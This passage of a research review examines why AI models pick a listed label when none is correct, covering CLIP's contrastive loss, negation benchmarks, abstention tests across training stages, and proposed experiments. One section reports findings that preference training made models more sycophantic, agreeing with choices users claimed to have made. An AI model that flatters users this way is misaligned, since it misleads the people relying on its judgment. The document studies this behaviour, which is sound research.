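But every image in CLIP's training has a matching caption, and the target always puts the image's entire share on that caption. "No text fits" would require a target of 0 for every caption, which is impossible with this loss because the shares must add up to 1. The loss also doesn't set a level of similarity below which a text fails to fit. Adding 0.1 to every similarity in the batch leaves the loss unchanged, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor. These are inferences from the formula, not experimental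 results.

In practice, CLIP-like models still give lower scores to images without a match. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, had an AUROC of 83.54%, below GPT-4o's but well above those of InternVL2-76B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison somewhat favours OpenCLIP, because all-or-nothing confidence scores lower the generative models' AUROC. So contrastive training can produce good sensitivity without any examples of unmatched images, but it doesn't supply a criterion for deciding that an image has no match.

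Generative models usually learn from captions in a different way. According to Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, the most common objective in their first image stage is to generate the text, one token at a time:

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | image, w₁ … wₜ₋₁).

Every caption here belongs to its image, so "positive pairs" is a fair description. But this loss also trains the model against wrong words, because raising the probability of "donut" for the donut picture lowers the probability of "bagel" in the same position.

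Captioning trains a model to produce text, not to judge text it is given, such as a label set. The captioning loss does not reward a model for treating its input as true, so the step from captions to label sets is the weakest part of the argument. This too is an inference. Bai and colleagues note that some developers add a contrastive loss or an image-text matching loss, which trains the model to predict whether a text belongs to an image. Such training teaches a model to reject text that doesn't match the image.

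SigLIP, a later model of the same general type as CLIP, uses a sigmoid loss, which turns the similarity of each image-text pair into a separate probability that the two match. The target for every mismatched pair is "no match". All the labels on a list can then get a low probability at once. If CLIP's lack of a "no match" target were the problem, SigLIP should be better at rejecting whole lists. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) found that SigLIP was no better than CLIP at understanding negation, but the study's multiple-choice questions always included a right answer, so they couldn't have revealed an advantage in rejecting whole lists.

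An older experiment comes closer to testing the idea. In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and added a second text encoder for "no" texts, such as "a photo without a dog". Given an image and a caption, the model learned to choose the caption if it belonged to the image and its "no" version if it didn't. In one way of using the model, it picks the best label on the list, then rejects the whole list if the "no" version of that label fits the image better.

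Wang and colleagues' method beat seven others by at least 2.34 points in AUROC and 11.64 points in false positive rate when the label set was ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Explicitly training a model to reject text therefore seems to help. But they also changed the architecture and the decision rule, so this training may not account for all of the improvement.

### Ignoring the word "not"

Much of the evidence that people might cite for the hypothesis concerns negation. Alhamoud and colleagues built NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In its multiple-choice part, a model picks the right description of an image from four. The right one may affirm something ("This image includes a dog"), deny something ("This image does not include a cat") or do both. On photographs from VOC2007, a set with 20 types of object, CLIP got 82% of the affirmative questions right and 3% of the negated ones. Pokhrel,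 Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, obtained nearly the same result when they tested CLIP on the benchmark again:

| Images | Right answer affirms | Right answer does both | Right answer only denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 69.1% | 39.3% | 6.8% |
| VOC2007 | 82.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |

A model that ignores the word "not" can score far below the 25% expected from guessing. Given an image of a dog, it treats "does not include a dog" as "dog", which matches the image very well, and treats the correct answer, "does not include a cat", as "cat". Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models' errors were of this kind, where the chosen answer denied an object that was plainly in the image. They call this *affirmation bias*.

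One paper, *TNG-CLIP* (Cai, Thomason and Rostami, 2025), reports a much lower baseline for CLIP on the COCO questions, averaging 16.28% overall and 21.89% on the affirmative ones. Alhamoud and colleagues report an average of 39.2%, and the three COCO figures in the table average 38.4%. If CLIP's problem is ignoring "not", it also shouldn't score below chance on plain affirmative captions. The lower baseline probably reflects a difference in how Cai and colleagues ran the test, and it makes their own method's improvement, to 52.5%, look larger than it is.

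Affirmation bias differs from positive bias, despite the similar names. CLIP's errors on NegBench depend closely on the image, because CLIP picks the text that mentions the object shown. It would give "bicycle" a low score for a picture of a dog.

GPT-4o's results also suggest that handling "not" and recognizing that no listed class fits are separate skills. Kamath and colleagues had models choose among four options, using captions such as "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]". GPT-4o scored 22.2%, below both chance (25%) and LLaVA-1.5-7B (33.4%). Yet it had the best AUROC among the generative models that Kim and colleagues tested on unlisted classes.

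The two problems may still overlap, because most rejection options contain a negation. If a contrastive model treats "none of these classes" as "these classes", the option can't work as intended. Generative models could have a milder version of this problem. Replacing the phrase with a word such as ABSTAIN would avoid it, but Kim and Jung's models still made many invalid forced choices when given that word.

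### Is the training data to blame for the negation problem?

Both Alhamoud and colleagues and Park and colleagues blame the shortage of negated captions, and both tried adding some. Alhamoud and colleagues started from CC12M, a set of about 10 million image-text pairs. They had a language model suggest objects that might plausibly appear in each picture, confirmed with an object detector that those objects were absent, and wrote them into new captions. They also made multiple-choice items with one correct caption and three near misses. These are CLIP's results on COCO after different kinds of training:

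| Further training | Negation questions | Ordinary retrieval (right image in top 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 54.8% |
| Ordinary captions | 34.7% | 58.8% |
| Negated captions | 47.3% | 58.5% |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice items | 54.4% | 54.2% |

The comparison with ordinary captions rules out extra training as the reason for the improvement. It also provides the only direct sign that more matched pairs make things worse, since CLIP's score on negation questions fell by 4.5 points. But the effect isn't consistent. Ordinary captions changed the COCO score of NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to be more sensitive to sentence structure, from 28.6% to 28.9% and raised its score on video questions from 27.3% to 31.6%.

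Park and colleagues trained only CLIP's text encoder, on 229,000 pairs with negated captions. The smallest model then chose correctly between a statement that an object is present and one that it is absent 80.15% of the time, up from 70.97%. Its ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 62.02% to 60.97%, while the largest model's rose slightly. But ImageNet's list of labels always includes the right one, and neither team tested whether its models had become better at rejecting a list that doesn't.

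Adding ordinary training data doesn't seem to solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP with different model sizes and amounts of training. The models' error rate on negation stayed at about 87%, and extra computing power reduced it only very slightly.

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that the data is only part of the explanation. CLIP encodes each text as a single vector, which must represent the objects, their positions, which attributes belong to which object, and what is negated. They think one vector can't do this reliably. They also point out that a batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so ignoring "not" barely increases the training loss, even with very large batches.

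Experiments by Sammani and colleagues suggest that CLIP can handle negation better than it normally does. A simple classifier trained on the text encoder's internal states could tell captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy, though it may have just detected words such as "no". But when they pushed the internal states in the direction the classifier had found, CLIP's top result for simple negated searches was right 54.3% of the time, up from 44.9%. A model trained on millions of synthetic negated captions scored 53.1%. So a single vector can carry at least some useful information about negation, and the limit is less absolute than the geometric argument implies.

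They also question how much earlier training on negated captions achieved. Using a vision-language model as a judge, they checked separately whether the top result matched the rest of the description and whether it left out the negated object. Among results that matched the rest of the description, the negated object was absent about 84% of the time for the original CLIP, 85% for NegCLIP and 87% for the model trained by Alhamoud and colleagues. NegCLIP looked much better overall mainly because it was better at finding pictures that matched the rest of the description.

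Pokhrel and colleagues improved results without retraining CLIP. Their program splits a caption into what it affirms and what it denies. It uses CLIP to score how strongly the image matches the denied object, then reverses that part of the score. A version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B rose from 24.8% to 82.4% on the COCO questions and from 27.6% to 93.0% on VOC2007. CLIP evidently has much of the visual information it needs to recognise an absence.

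Their method also fits the point about CLIP's missing threshold. To score a caption such as "no chair" on its own, they had to use a separate set of images to estimate how much similarity to "chair" counts as a chair being present. They got their best scores without this estimate, by comparing the objects named in the competing options. That comparison works only when one of the options is right, so it can't be relied on when the right label is missing from the label set.

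### Saying "yes" to absent objects

Research on yes-or-no questions is closer to what Kim and colleagues mean by positive bias. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, noted that the generative models of the time tended to answer "yes" to almost anything, and that most had been tuned only on questions and requests that matched the image. They built LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 examples, including negative ones that mention objects missing from the image, give objects in it the wrong attributes, or get facts wrong.

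They then varied the mix of examples and measured how often the model answered correctly:

| Positive to negative examples | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | nearly 100% | under 10% |
| 2:1 | 95% | 50–59% |
| 1:1 | 92% | 80–89% |
| 1:2 | 87% | 80–89% |
| All negative | 10% | at least 90% |

The model learns to give whichever answer is common in training. It almost never outputs "no" after training on only positive examples, or "yes" after training on only negative ones. This is the best causal evidence for any part of the hypothesis.

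But the examples are instructions with answers, not captions. The experiment therefore supports the idea that one-sided data produces one-sided answers, but as an effect of instruction tuning, which belongs to the alignment explanation. Bai and colleagues also link the tendency to answer "yes" to instruction data, where negative examples and refusals are rare.

The negative examples made models say "no" more often, but most of the improvement was in telling true statements from false ones. On a separate benchmark, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on questions whose answer was "no" and from 62% to 69% on those whose answer was "yes". If "no" counts as a rejection, d′ rose from 0.43 to 1.27, while c fell only from 0.09 to −0.14.

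Results on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture, give a clearer view of the "yes" habit. Liu and colleagues report accuracy and F1. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so these two scores determine how often each model wrongly said "yes", to within about five percentage points:

| Model | "Yes" to a random absent object | "Yes" to an absent object that often appears with those shown |
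|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B | 97% | 97% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B | 96% | 51% |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B after LRV-Instruction | 28% | 65% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGPT4-13B | 20% | 41% |

After training on LRV-Instruction, mPLUG-Owl said "yes" to far fewer random absent objects but apparently to more of the plausible ones. The increase may not be reliable, because the original model oddly did better on the harder questions. The trained model still accepted about two thirds of the plausible absent objects. Models similarly tend to choose plausible wrong labels when researchers delete the right one from a list.

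MiniGPT4 does not fit well with the claim that training on captions causes a general "yes" bias. Liu and colleagues say that its instruction tuning used only captioning tasks, yet it answered "yes" to questions about absent objects far less often than LLaVA, which uses the same family of language model and was trained on conversations about images.

The same figures can also be read as support for the image-text explanation. MiniGPT4 and InstructBLIP both build on BLIP-2, which was trained with contrastive and matching losses and so had practice at rejecting mismatched text. As the explanation predicts, these two models originally answered "yes" to the fewest random absent objects. But the pattern does not hold for plausible absent objects, where InstructBLIP answered "yes" more often than the original mPLUG-Owl. The models also differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint.

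### What would isolate this cause

None of these findings is directly about label sets. A model can learn to answer "no" when asked whether an image shows a bagel and still choose "bagel" when asked which of ten labels fits. Similarly, Miyai and colleagues trained a model to reject unrelated options, but it still chose an answer from most lists whose options were close but wrong. Text-only models also choose from lists with no valid option, so training on matched image-text pairs can't be the only cause. The class-order effect, which Kim and colleagues also link to captions, concerns a label's position in the list.

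CLIPN and LRV-Instruction both show that training models to reject text can help, but this doesn't establish that training on matched pairs caused their reluctance to reject it. That reluctance could come from the language model's original training, and negative examples about images could still reduce it.

A proper test would start with a language model that has had no alignment training and add image input to several copies of it. All the copies would see the same images for the same number of steps, but with different text:

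- Copy A only generates matching captions.
- Copy B also judges whether a given text fits the image, and half of the texts don't fit. Many of these should be near misses, such as "bagel" for a donut.
- Copy C does the same judging task, but every text fits.

The researchers would test each copy before instruction tuning, showing it the same items once with the right label listed and once with it deleted. Both versions of the list would be run twice, with a rejection option worded first as "none of the above" and then as ABSTAIN. Models follow instructions poorly at this stage, so the prompt would need a few worked examples, half choosing a listed label and half rejecting the list.

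If matched captions cause reluctance, Copy A's criterion should rise as it is trained on more of them, while its sensitivity stays the same or improves. If the criterion is high from the start and doesn't change, the reluctance came from the language model. Running the original language model on written descriptions of the same pictures would help confirm this. Comparing Copies B and C would show whether mismatched text itself matters, because they are trained on the same task and differ only in whether "no" is ever the right answer.

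Researchers could test the claim about the contrastive loss with a smaller experiment. They would train two models from scratch on the same pairs, one with CLIP's loss and one with the sigmoid loss, and choose a single rejection threshold for each. If an explicit "no match" target matters, the sigmoid model's threshold should still work when the label set changes, but the CLIP-loss model's should need adjusting.

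## Does alignment training cause it?

If alignment training causes the behaviour, text-only models should reject a list of options less often after alignment training than before. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, came closest to testing this. They gave models multiple-choice questions with no right answer listed, and for a few models they compared versions from before and after alignment training.

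### Two wrong answers and an instruction to choose

The main test by Góral and colleagues uses simple addition. One question asks for 59 + 63 and offers only two wrong answers, 117 and 123. The prompt includes the instruction "Respond solely with A or B" and deliberately omits an option to reject both. They also used 200 medical questions and 400 questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

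Each question came in three versions. The standard version had no added instruction, the second included a warning that the answer might not be among the options, and the third included an instruction to choose exactly one option. A model earned credit for pointing out that neither option was right or for giving the right answer even though it wasn't listed. As a control, the models also answered questions with one right and one wrong option.

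These are the addition scores for the models tested at more than one stage of training:

| Model | Warned | Standard | Told to choose one | Control (right answer listed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, aligned | 53% | 16% | 16% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 49% | 40.9% | 33.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, aligned | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 90.9% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
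| Qwen2.5-14B, aligned | 88.2% | 39% | 55.5% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 99% | 92% | 94.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-tuned | 30% | 12% | 42.5% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, after reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the standard version, all three Qwen models did much worse after alignment training. The two 7B models showed the same pattern on MMLU, but the 14B base model did not outperform its aligned version. The base and aligned 14B models also performed almost equally on addition when the prompt warned that the answer might be missing. Alignment training seems mainly to have changed how the 14B model behaved without that warning.

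DeepSeekMath is the only model in the table with separate results for instruction tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed. Its score fell from 92% to 12% with instruction tuning, then rose to 100% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also improved on the instruction-tuned version's MMLU score. If training made this model less likely to reject the options, instruction tuning was the cause, and reinforcement learning reversed the effect.

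Instruction tuning also lowered DeepSeekMath's score by 14 points in the control, where the correct sum was listed. That is odd for a maths model, and the tuning or the prompt format may have disrupted its answers in general. But general disruption can't explain the much larger fall of 80 points in the standard version.

### What "RLHF" means here

Góral and colleagues call all the finished models "RLHF", but their summary of how developers trained them shows that the term covers different training methods. Qwen2.5's preference training used DPO and reinforcement learning, with human and automatic labels for qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness.

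DeepSeekMath's last training stage used reinforcement learning on questions with step-by-step answers, and its labels came automatically from benchmarks. This stage seems to have rewarded correct answers rather than answers that people prefer. Góral and colleagues conclude that careful alignment with human feedback can restore a model's willingness to question the options, but DeepSeekMath's 100% result doesn't support that conclusion.

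The label is harder to interpret for Qwen2-Math. The summary lists DPO and reinforcement learning, but it also gives the context length of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. The training details may therefore also describe that model instead of Qwen2-Math.

None of the comparisons isolates the effect of training on human preferences. The Qwen comparisons show the combined effect of instruction tuning and all later training. DeepSeekMath separates the stages, but its last stage probably wasn't preference training.

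### Credit for ignoring the instruction

A model can get a perfect score on the addition test without judging the options. If it ignores them and writes "122", it is marked correct whether or not 122 is listed. Base models have had little or no training to obey an instruction such as "Respond solely with A or B", so some of their high scores may come from ignoring the instruction. The scores also can't give a meaningful criterion (c), because they don't show whether a model rejected the list or never considered it.

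Base models may have had a further advantage because they tend to keep writing. In one sample answer, the base version of Qwen2-Math finished the addition problem, then invented more questions and answered them. A model that writes up to the 128-token limit has more chances to state the right sum than one that stops after "A". For the less straightforward answers, the scoring rule gave credit even if the model first chose a letter and then proposed a different answer.

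The same sample is also evidence that the base model sometimes checks the options. When asked to think step by step, it calculated 122 and wrote that this was not listed. Failure to follow instructions therefore can't explain everything the base models got right.

Góral and colleagues varied the prompt, and their results suggest that the instruction to give only a letter strongly affects the score. In a follow-up with prompts designed to test deference to authority, removing that instruction raised the score from 9.1% to 83.6% in the standard version and from 0% to 95.5% in the version meant to press hardest for a choice. The training was the same with and without the instruction, so the model had not lost the ability to notice that both answers were wrong.

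Even small changes in wording had large effects. Llama 3.1-405B, an aligned model, scored 42.5% with the original instruction but averaged 80.2% across six phrasings of it. The base version of Qwen2-Math fell from 98% to an average of 82.3%. The aligned model and the base model therefore averaged almost the same score, although they differ greatly in size.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% with the warning and 0.1% without it. (The second figure may be a misprint for 10%. Most of the other scores fit totals of 110 or 200 questions, and even one success in 200 would give 0.5%.) The model could clearly do the sums and reject both options, but it rarely or never did so without the warning. GPT-4o scored only 0.9% even with the warning, so permission to reject both options wasn't enough on its own for every aligned model.

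Góral and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning also helped, with improvements of more than 85%. But Claude 3 Haiku still calculated 122 and then concluded that the answer was "B. 123". Part of the gain may come from the length limit. In its sample answer, Llama 3.1-405B writes that 122 isn't an option, starts to explain which option it will pick, and breaks off mid-sentence. If the limit cut that answer short, the model may have received credit even though it was about to choose a wrong option.

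In another variation, the options for the addition problems were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku always chose one of them, while Llama 3.1-405B and the base version of Qwen2-Math never did. Poor arithmetic can't explain choosing a noun. When the options were two wrong numbers and one was closer to the right sum, GPT-4o mini chose the closer one 54% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 53%, so they weren't picking the best approximation either. Both results look more like following the format than choosing an option because it fits.

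But GPT-4o did not always choose one of the listed options. Góral and colleagues gave it 50 questions with two bad options, most of them dangerous, such as mixing bleach with ammonia. With the standard prompt, it declined to choose 88% of the time, although it had never declined when both options were wrong sums. A plausible reason is that its developers trained it to refuse dangerous advice but not to reject wrong sums. The refusals show only that an aligned model can decline to choose from a list when there is a reason beyond the options being wrong.

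The published scores also don't always agree. For the standard version, the main results give GPT-4o mini 58% and Llama 3.1-70B 60%, but a later count of 1,530 answers per model implies about 11% and 16%. The two sets of results may come from different questions. A discrepancy like this probably can't explain Qwen2-Math's drop from 99% to 16%, but it might explain Qwen2.5-14B's drop from 80% to 39%.

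The models did about as badly on the medical questions as on addition, so higher stakes made little difference. Model size mattered more. With the warning, the aligned Llama 3.1 models scored 0% at 8 billion parameters, 86.4% at 70 billion and 100% at 405 billion, so alignment training evidently doesn't make all models equally unlikely to reject a list.

Kim and Jung took their general-knowledge questions from the same 400 MMLU items as Góral and colleagues, but removed 60 that might still have had a right option. Some of the answers that Góral and colleagues counted as failures may therefore have been defensible. Even when explicitly told to abstain if no option was valid, GPT-5-mini made an invalid forced choice on 42.2% of the questions that it had reliably answered before. Aligned models therefore make invalid choices that the "solely A or B" instruction doesn't explain. But Kim and Jung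 tested no base models, so their result doesn't show whether alignment training caused these choices.

### Do people pass the habit on?

Góral and colleagues suggest that models may learn this behaviour from people. They asked 50 volunteers, recruited through social media, to answer 30 addition questions, three of which had no correct option. The volunteers typed their answers into a text box, so they could write an unlisted number or object to the question.

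The published results can't all be correct. On average, people reportedly caught 2.02 of the three trick questions. But 14 people reportedly caught none and 15 missed exactly one. Even if the other 21 people caught all three, the average would be

(14 × 0 + 15 × 2 + 21 × 3) / 50 = 1.86.

The claim that over 80% of people struggled with the trick questions is also doubtful. It may be based on only eight people getting all 30 questions right, but the other 84% would include anyone who caught every trick question and got an ordinary sum wrong.

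If the average of 2.02 is right, people caught about two thirds of the trick questions. That is close to the human result Tong and colleagues report for HumbleBench, but well below the human scores in KNOW-NO. People sometimes make invalid forced choices, but these small studies don't establish how often.

They also don't show that the habit reaches a model through its training data. Comparing two answers written by a model is a different task from taking a quiz. A person might choose "B. 123" in a hurry and still prefer an answer that points out that the sum is 122.

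Góral and colleagues looked for errors in real preference data using HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which one answer in each pair is marked as preferred. They used GPT-4o to select mathematical questions, sampled 50 at random, and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were wrong. Because the sample is small, the true rate among such questions could be anywhere from about 29% to 56%. They looked only at mathematics, so the result can't be used to estimate the error rate in the rest of the dataset.

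A wrong preferred answer isn't necessarily a bad preference, because the other answer may be worse. Góral and colleagues print three examples:

- For the square root of 9, the preferred answer is 3.16 and the rejected one is 3. This is a clear mistake by the rater.
- For 23z + 3 = 10, the preferred answer is 0.7 and the rejected one is about 2.6. Both are wrong, since z is about 0.30, but the preferred answer is closer.
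- For 27 + 10, neither answer gives a number.

None of these examples involves a list of options. Even a high error rate would show only that raters sometimes prefer wrong answers. Training on those preferences might make a model less accurate without making it reluctant to reject a list. The relevant evidence would be pairs in which one answer rejects a faulty list, the other picks an option from it, and the rater prefers the second.

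Góral and colleagues also suggest that Llama 3.1 may have done well because its annotators could write their own answer if they disliked the ones on offer. But the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0% in all three versions of the addition test, so this way of collecting preferences isn't enough by itself.

### Open models with every stage released

Tülu 3 is a series of open models built on Llama 3.1, with a public checkpoint after each stage of training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested these checkpoints on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with ones a model shouldn't answer directly, for instance because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. The table shows how often each checkpoint abstained when it should have, and its accuracy on answerable questions.

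| Stage | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After instruction tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

The results are almost the opposite of what we would expect if alignment training were the cause. DPO raised abstention by ten points in both model sizes. Instruction tuning made little difference to the smaller model and improved the larger one. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, lowered abstention by only one or two points.

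The one important exception was that abstention fell sharply during instruction tuning when the context left out information needed to answer the question. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few questions of this kind. This explanation fits the fall in DeepSeekMath's score after instruction tuning, and it suggests that the examples used for tuning matter more than whether a model is tuned.

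Most of these questions don't involve a missing label, so the results are only indirect evidence about classification. Kirichenko and colleagues also count an answer as abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty or challenges the question, even if it then gives partial information. DPO might teach a model to add such caveats without making it any more willing to say that none of the listed labels fits. The abstention figures cover only questions that the model should have abstained on, so they can't distinguish a lower criterion from better sensitivity.

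*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Moon tested 12 checkpoints from four open training recipes on multiple-choice questions and measured overconfidence, which is the average probability a model gives to its chosen option minus its accuracy. Between instruction tuning and the preference stage, overconfidence rose in all four recipes, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy barely changed. A model that is more confident in a listed option might well be less likely to reject the whole list.

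But this doesn't show that the models became more reluctant, because the right answer was always listed and most of the change seems to be a general sharpening of the probabilities. When Moon rescaled the probabilities with a single temperature for each checkpoint, the difference in calibration between stages nearly disappeared. On a separate test in which models could answer or abstain, scores improved from instruction tuning to the preference stage in all four recipes.

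Moon's results also suggest that the answer format matters. When the prompt told models to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%, while a line that only asked for brevity lowered it to 9%. "Respond solely with A or B" requires a brief reply and gives no way to abstain, so it would be a poor test of reluctance even if alignment training had no effect on reluctance.

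Other comparisons of training stages have measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked models about personal decisions with two reasonable options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. In four open training pipelines, models became more likely to agree with a choice the user claimed to have settled on. The sharpest rise was at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, where the increase in agreement from stating a preference, compared with asking a neutral question, grew from 19 points before DPO to 42 points after.

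This is the best evidence here that a preference stage can make a model more agreeable, and a model might treat a list of labels as a hint about what the user believes. But saying "yes" to Luna isn't an error, and a model can't tell from a list of ten labels which one the user wants. Parikh also didn't examine the preference pairs, so the result shows that the change happened at DPO, but not whether it came from what raters preferred.

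Alignment training can also make models less likely to agree with the user. Of the 106 models that Parikh tested, 35, mostly newer releases, were significantly less likely to agree when the user added "right?" to the question. None of the open pipelines produced this effect at any stage, so the developers of the newer models may have added a kind of training that the open pipelines lack.

### Training with and without examples of rejection

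Several experiments suggest that the mix of training examples makes a large difference. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning could cut the rate at which models refused unanswerable maths problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models recovered much of their ability to refuse and lost little accuracy on solvable problems.

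*AbstentionBench* shows a similar loss after training for reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B abstained correctly 66% of the time, but a version tuned on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did so 46% of the time. Correct abstention also fell from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1, a reasoning model built on it. Neither drop shows an effect of training on human preferences, because in both cases the developers were training the model to reason.

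These results need not contradict DeepSeekMath's rise to 100% after reinforcement learning, because the tests reward different behaviour. A model that always works out an answer and states it gets a perfect score on Góral and colleagues' addition questions, where giving the unlisted sum earns credit. It fails on unanswerable problems because they have no correct answer. Reinforcement learning may have taught both sets of models to produce an answer whatever the question.

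Training can also improve abstention and accuracy together. *Abstain-R1* (2026) included unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning. During training, the model abstained more often on those questions, explained better what was missing, and became more accurate on the answerable ones. Miyai and colleagues found a similar result when they tuned vision-language models on lists that lacked the right answer, though their models lost some ordinary accuracy.

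Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can therefore make models better or worse at rejecting a question, depending on the training examples. The effect of DPO is less clear. It coincided with more abstention in Tülu 3 and helped less than instruction tuning in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. None of these studies compares training on ordinary preference pairs with training on pairs that include faulty lists.

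### An experiment that could settle it

The public Olmo 3 checkpoints are limited as a test of the alignment explanation because their training stages don't cleanly separate the possible causes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, all descended from one base model. The instruction-tuned version starts from a model already tuned on reasoning examples, so comparing it with the base model mixes the effects of both kinds of tuning. A GPT model also judged some of the preference pairs, so a change during preference tuning wouldn't necessarily come from human raters.

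A decisive experiment would need new training runs. Researchers would start with one base model, preferably one whose pretraining contained no instruction data, and tune two copies:

- The *ordinary copy* trains on a normal mix of instructions. Whenever an example includes a list of options, the right answer is on it.
- The *rejection copy* trains on the same number of examples, but in about 10% of them the right answer is missing from the list and the example answer rejects the list. The remaining options are near misses. Each of these questions also appears with the right answer listed, so that the model doesn't simply learn to reject more lists.

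Each copy would then go through three versions of the next stage. The first would use ordinary preference pairs. The second would include pairs about faulty lists, in which the preferred answer rejects the list. The third, a control, would continue instruction tuning on only the preferred answers from the ordinary pairs, for the same number of steps. If the ordinary pairs raised the criterion but the control did not, the effect would come from the comparison between better and worse answers, not from the extra training or the text of the answers.

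The researchers would test the base model and all eight trained models on the same items, with and without the right label listed, using the same kind of prompt as in the proposed image-text experiment. The models would answer with a category name. The researchers would score only the first line, so that a base model couldn't get credit for naming the right category later in its output. They would count unlisted answers separately from rejections.

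The results would separate the possible causes like this:

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The criterion is already high in the base model and stays there | Pretraining |
| The criterion rises in the ordinary copy but not in the rejection copy | Too few examples of rejection in instruction tuning |
| The criterion rises in both copies | Some other feature of instruction tuning |
| The criterion rises further after ordinary preference pairs, but not after the control | Preference training |
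| Sensitivity falls and the criterion doesn't change | A loss of ability, not reluctance |

The test would need many items because a model that works well rarely rejects a good list, and the criterion, c, depends on the rate of these false rejections. With 1,000 lists of each kind and a false rejection rate of 1%, three false rejections more or fewer would change c by only about 0.06. The researchers should also repeat the training with different random seeds to check whether any difference between copies is larger than the difference between runs of the same recipe.

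Researchers should repeat the whole test with an added instruction to answer briefly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain when it was unlikely to be right. With a 75% threshold, the model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered 93% to 94% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. A rejection copy might likewise seem fixed with one prompt and fail with another.

An easier first step would use existing models. Six of the 13 Olmo 3 versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without instruction tuning or DPO. Some were rewarded for maths or code, and one for following instructions. If the version rewarded for following instructions had a higher criterion than the version rewarded for maths, that would suggest that training a model to follow instructions can bias it against rejecting a list, even without training on human preferences.

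## Other explanations and how to tell them apart

Training a model to follow instructions could make it reject fewer lists of options without giving it any aversion to unlisted categories. The model might answer as if one of the listed options is right, as a cooperative listener would, because someone who asks "Is this a bagel, a bicycle or a lamp?" usually believes that one of the three is right.

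### Reading the list as a promise

Relying on the list can be perfectly rational. Suppose a picture must show either a bagel or a donut, and its appearance is 20 times more likely for a donut. The label set includes "bagel" but not "donut". If the model assumes that 99% of label sets contain the right label, the odds that the picture shows a bagel are

(99/1) × (1/20) ≈ 5 to 1.

"Bagel" is then the best answer, even though the picture looks more like a donut. If the model instead assumes that half of all label sets lack the right label, the odds are 20 to 1 against "bagel", and it should reject the list.

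So picking a label when none is correct isn't necessarily a bias. If the prompt gives no hint that the list may be incomplete, "bagel" is a reasonable answer to a misleading question. An instruction to choose gives the model even more reason to pick a label, and Góral and colleagues found that removing this instruction made a model far more likely to object. A wrong label is harder to defend when the prompt includes a warning that every option may be wrong.

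Kim and Jung compared a prompt that stated only the scoring rule with one that warned that all the options might be wrong. The first offered 4 points for a correct answer, so a model could fairly infer that the list contained one. Averaged over six models, invalid forced choices on reliably solved questions fell from 36.1% with the first prompt to 20.7% with the second.

The assumption that one option must be right can therefore explain many of the failures, but more than half of them remained after the warning. The warning may not have fully removed this assumption in some models. For example, GPT-5-mini still looked for an "intended answer" among the options.

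A different test is to replace the right option with "None of the above". One of the options is then still right, so a model can choose it while following an instruction to pick a letter. A model that merely relies on the list to contain the right answer should do well on this test, unless it treats "None of the above" as filler.

### Choosing the least wrong option

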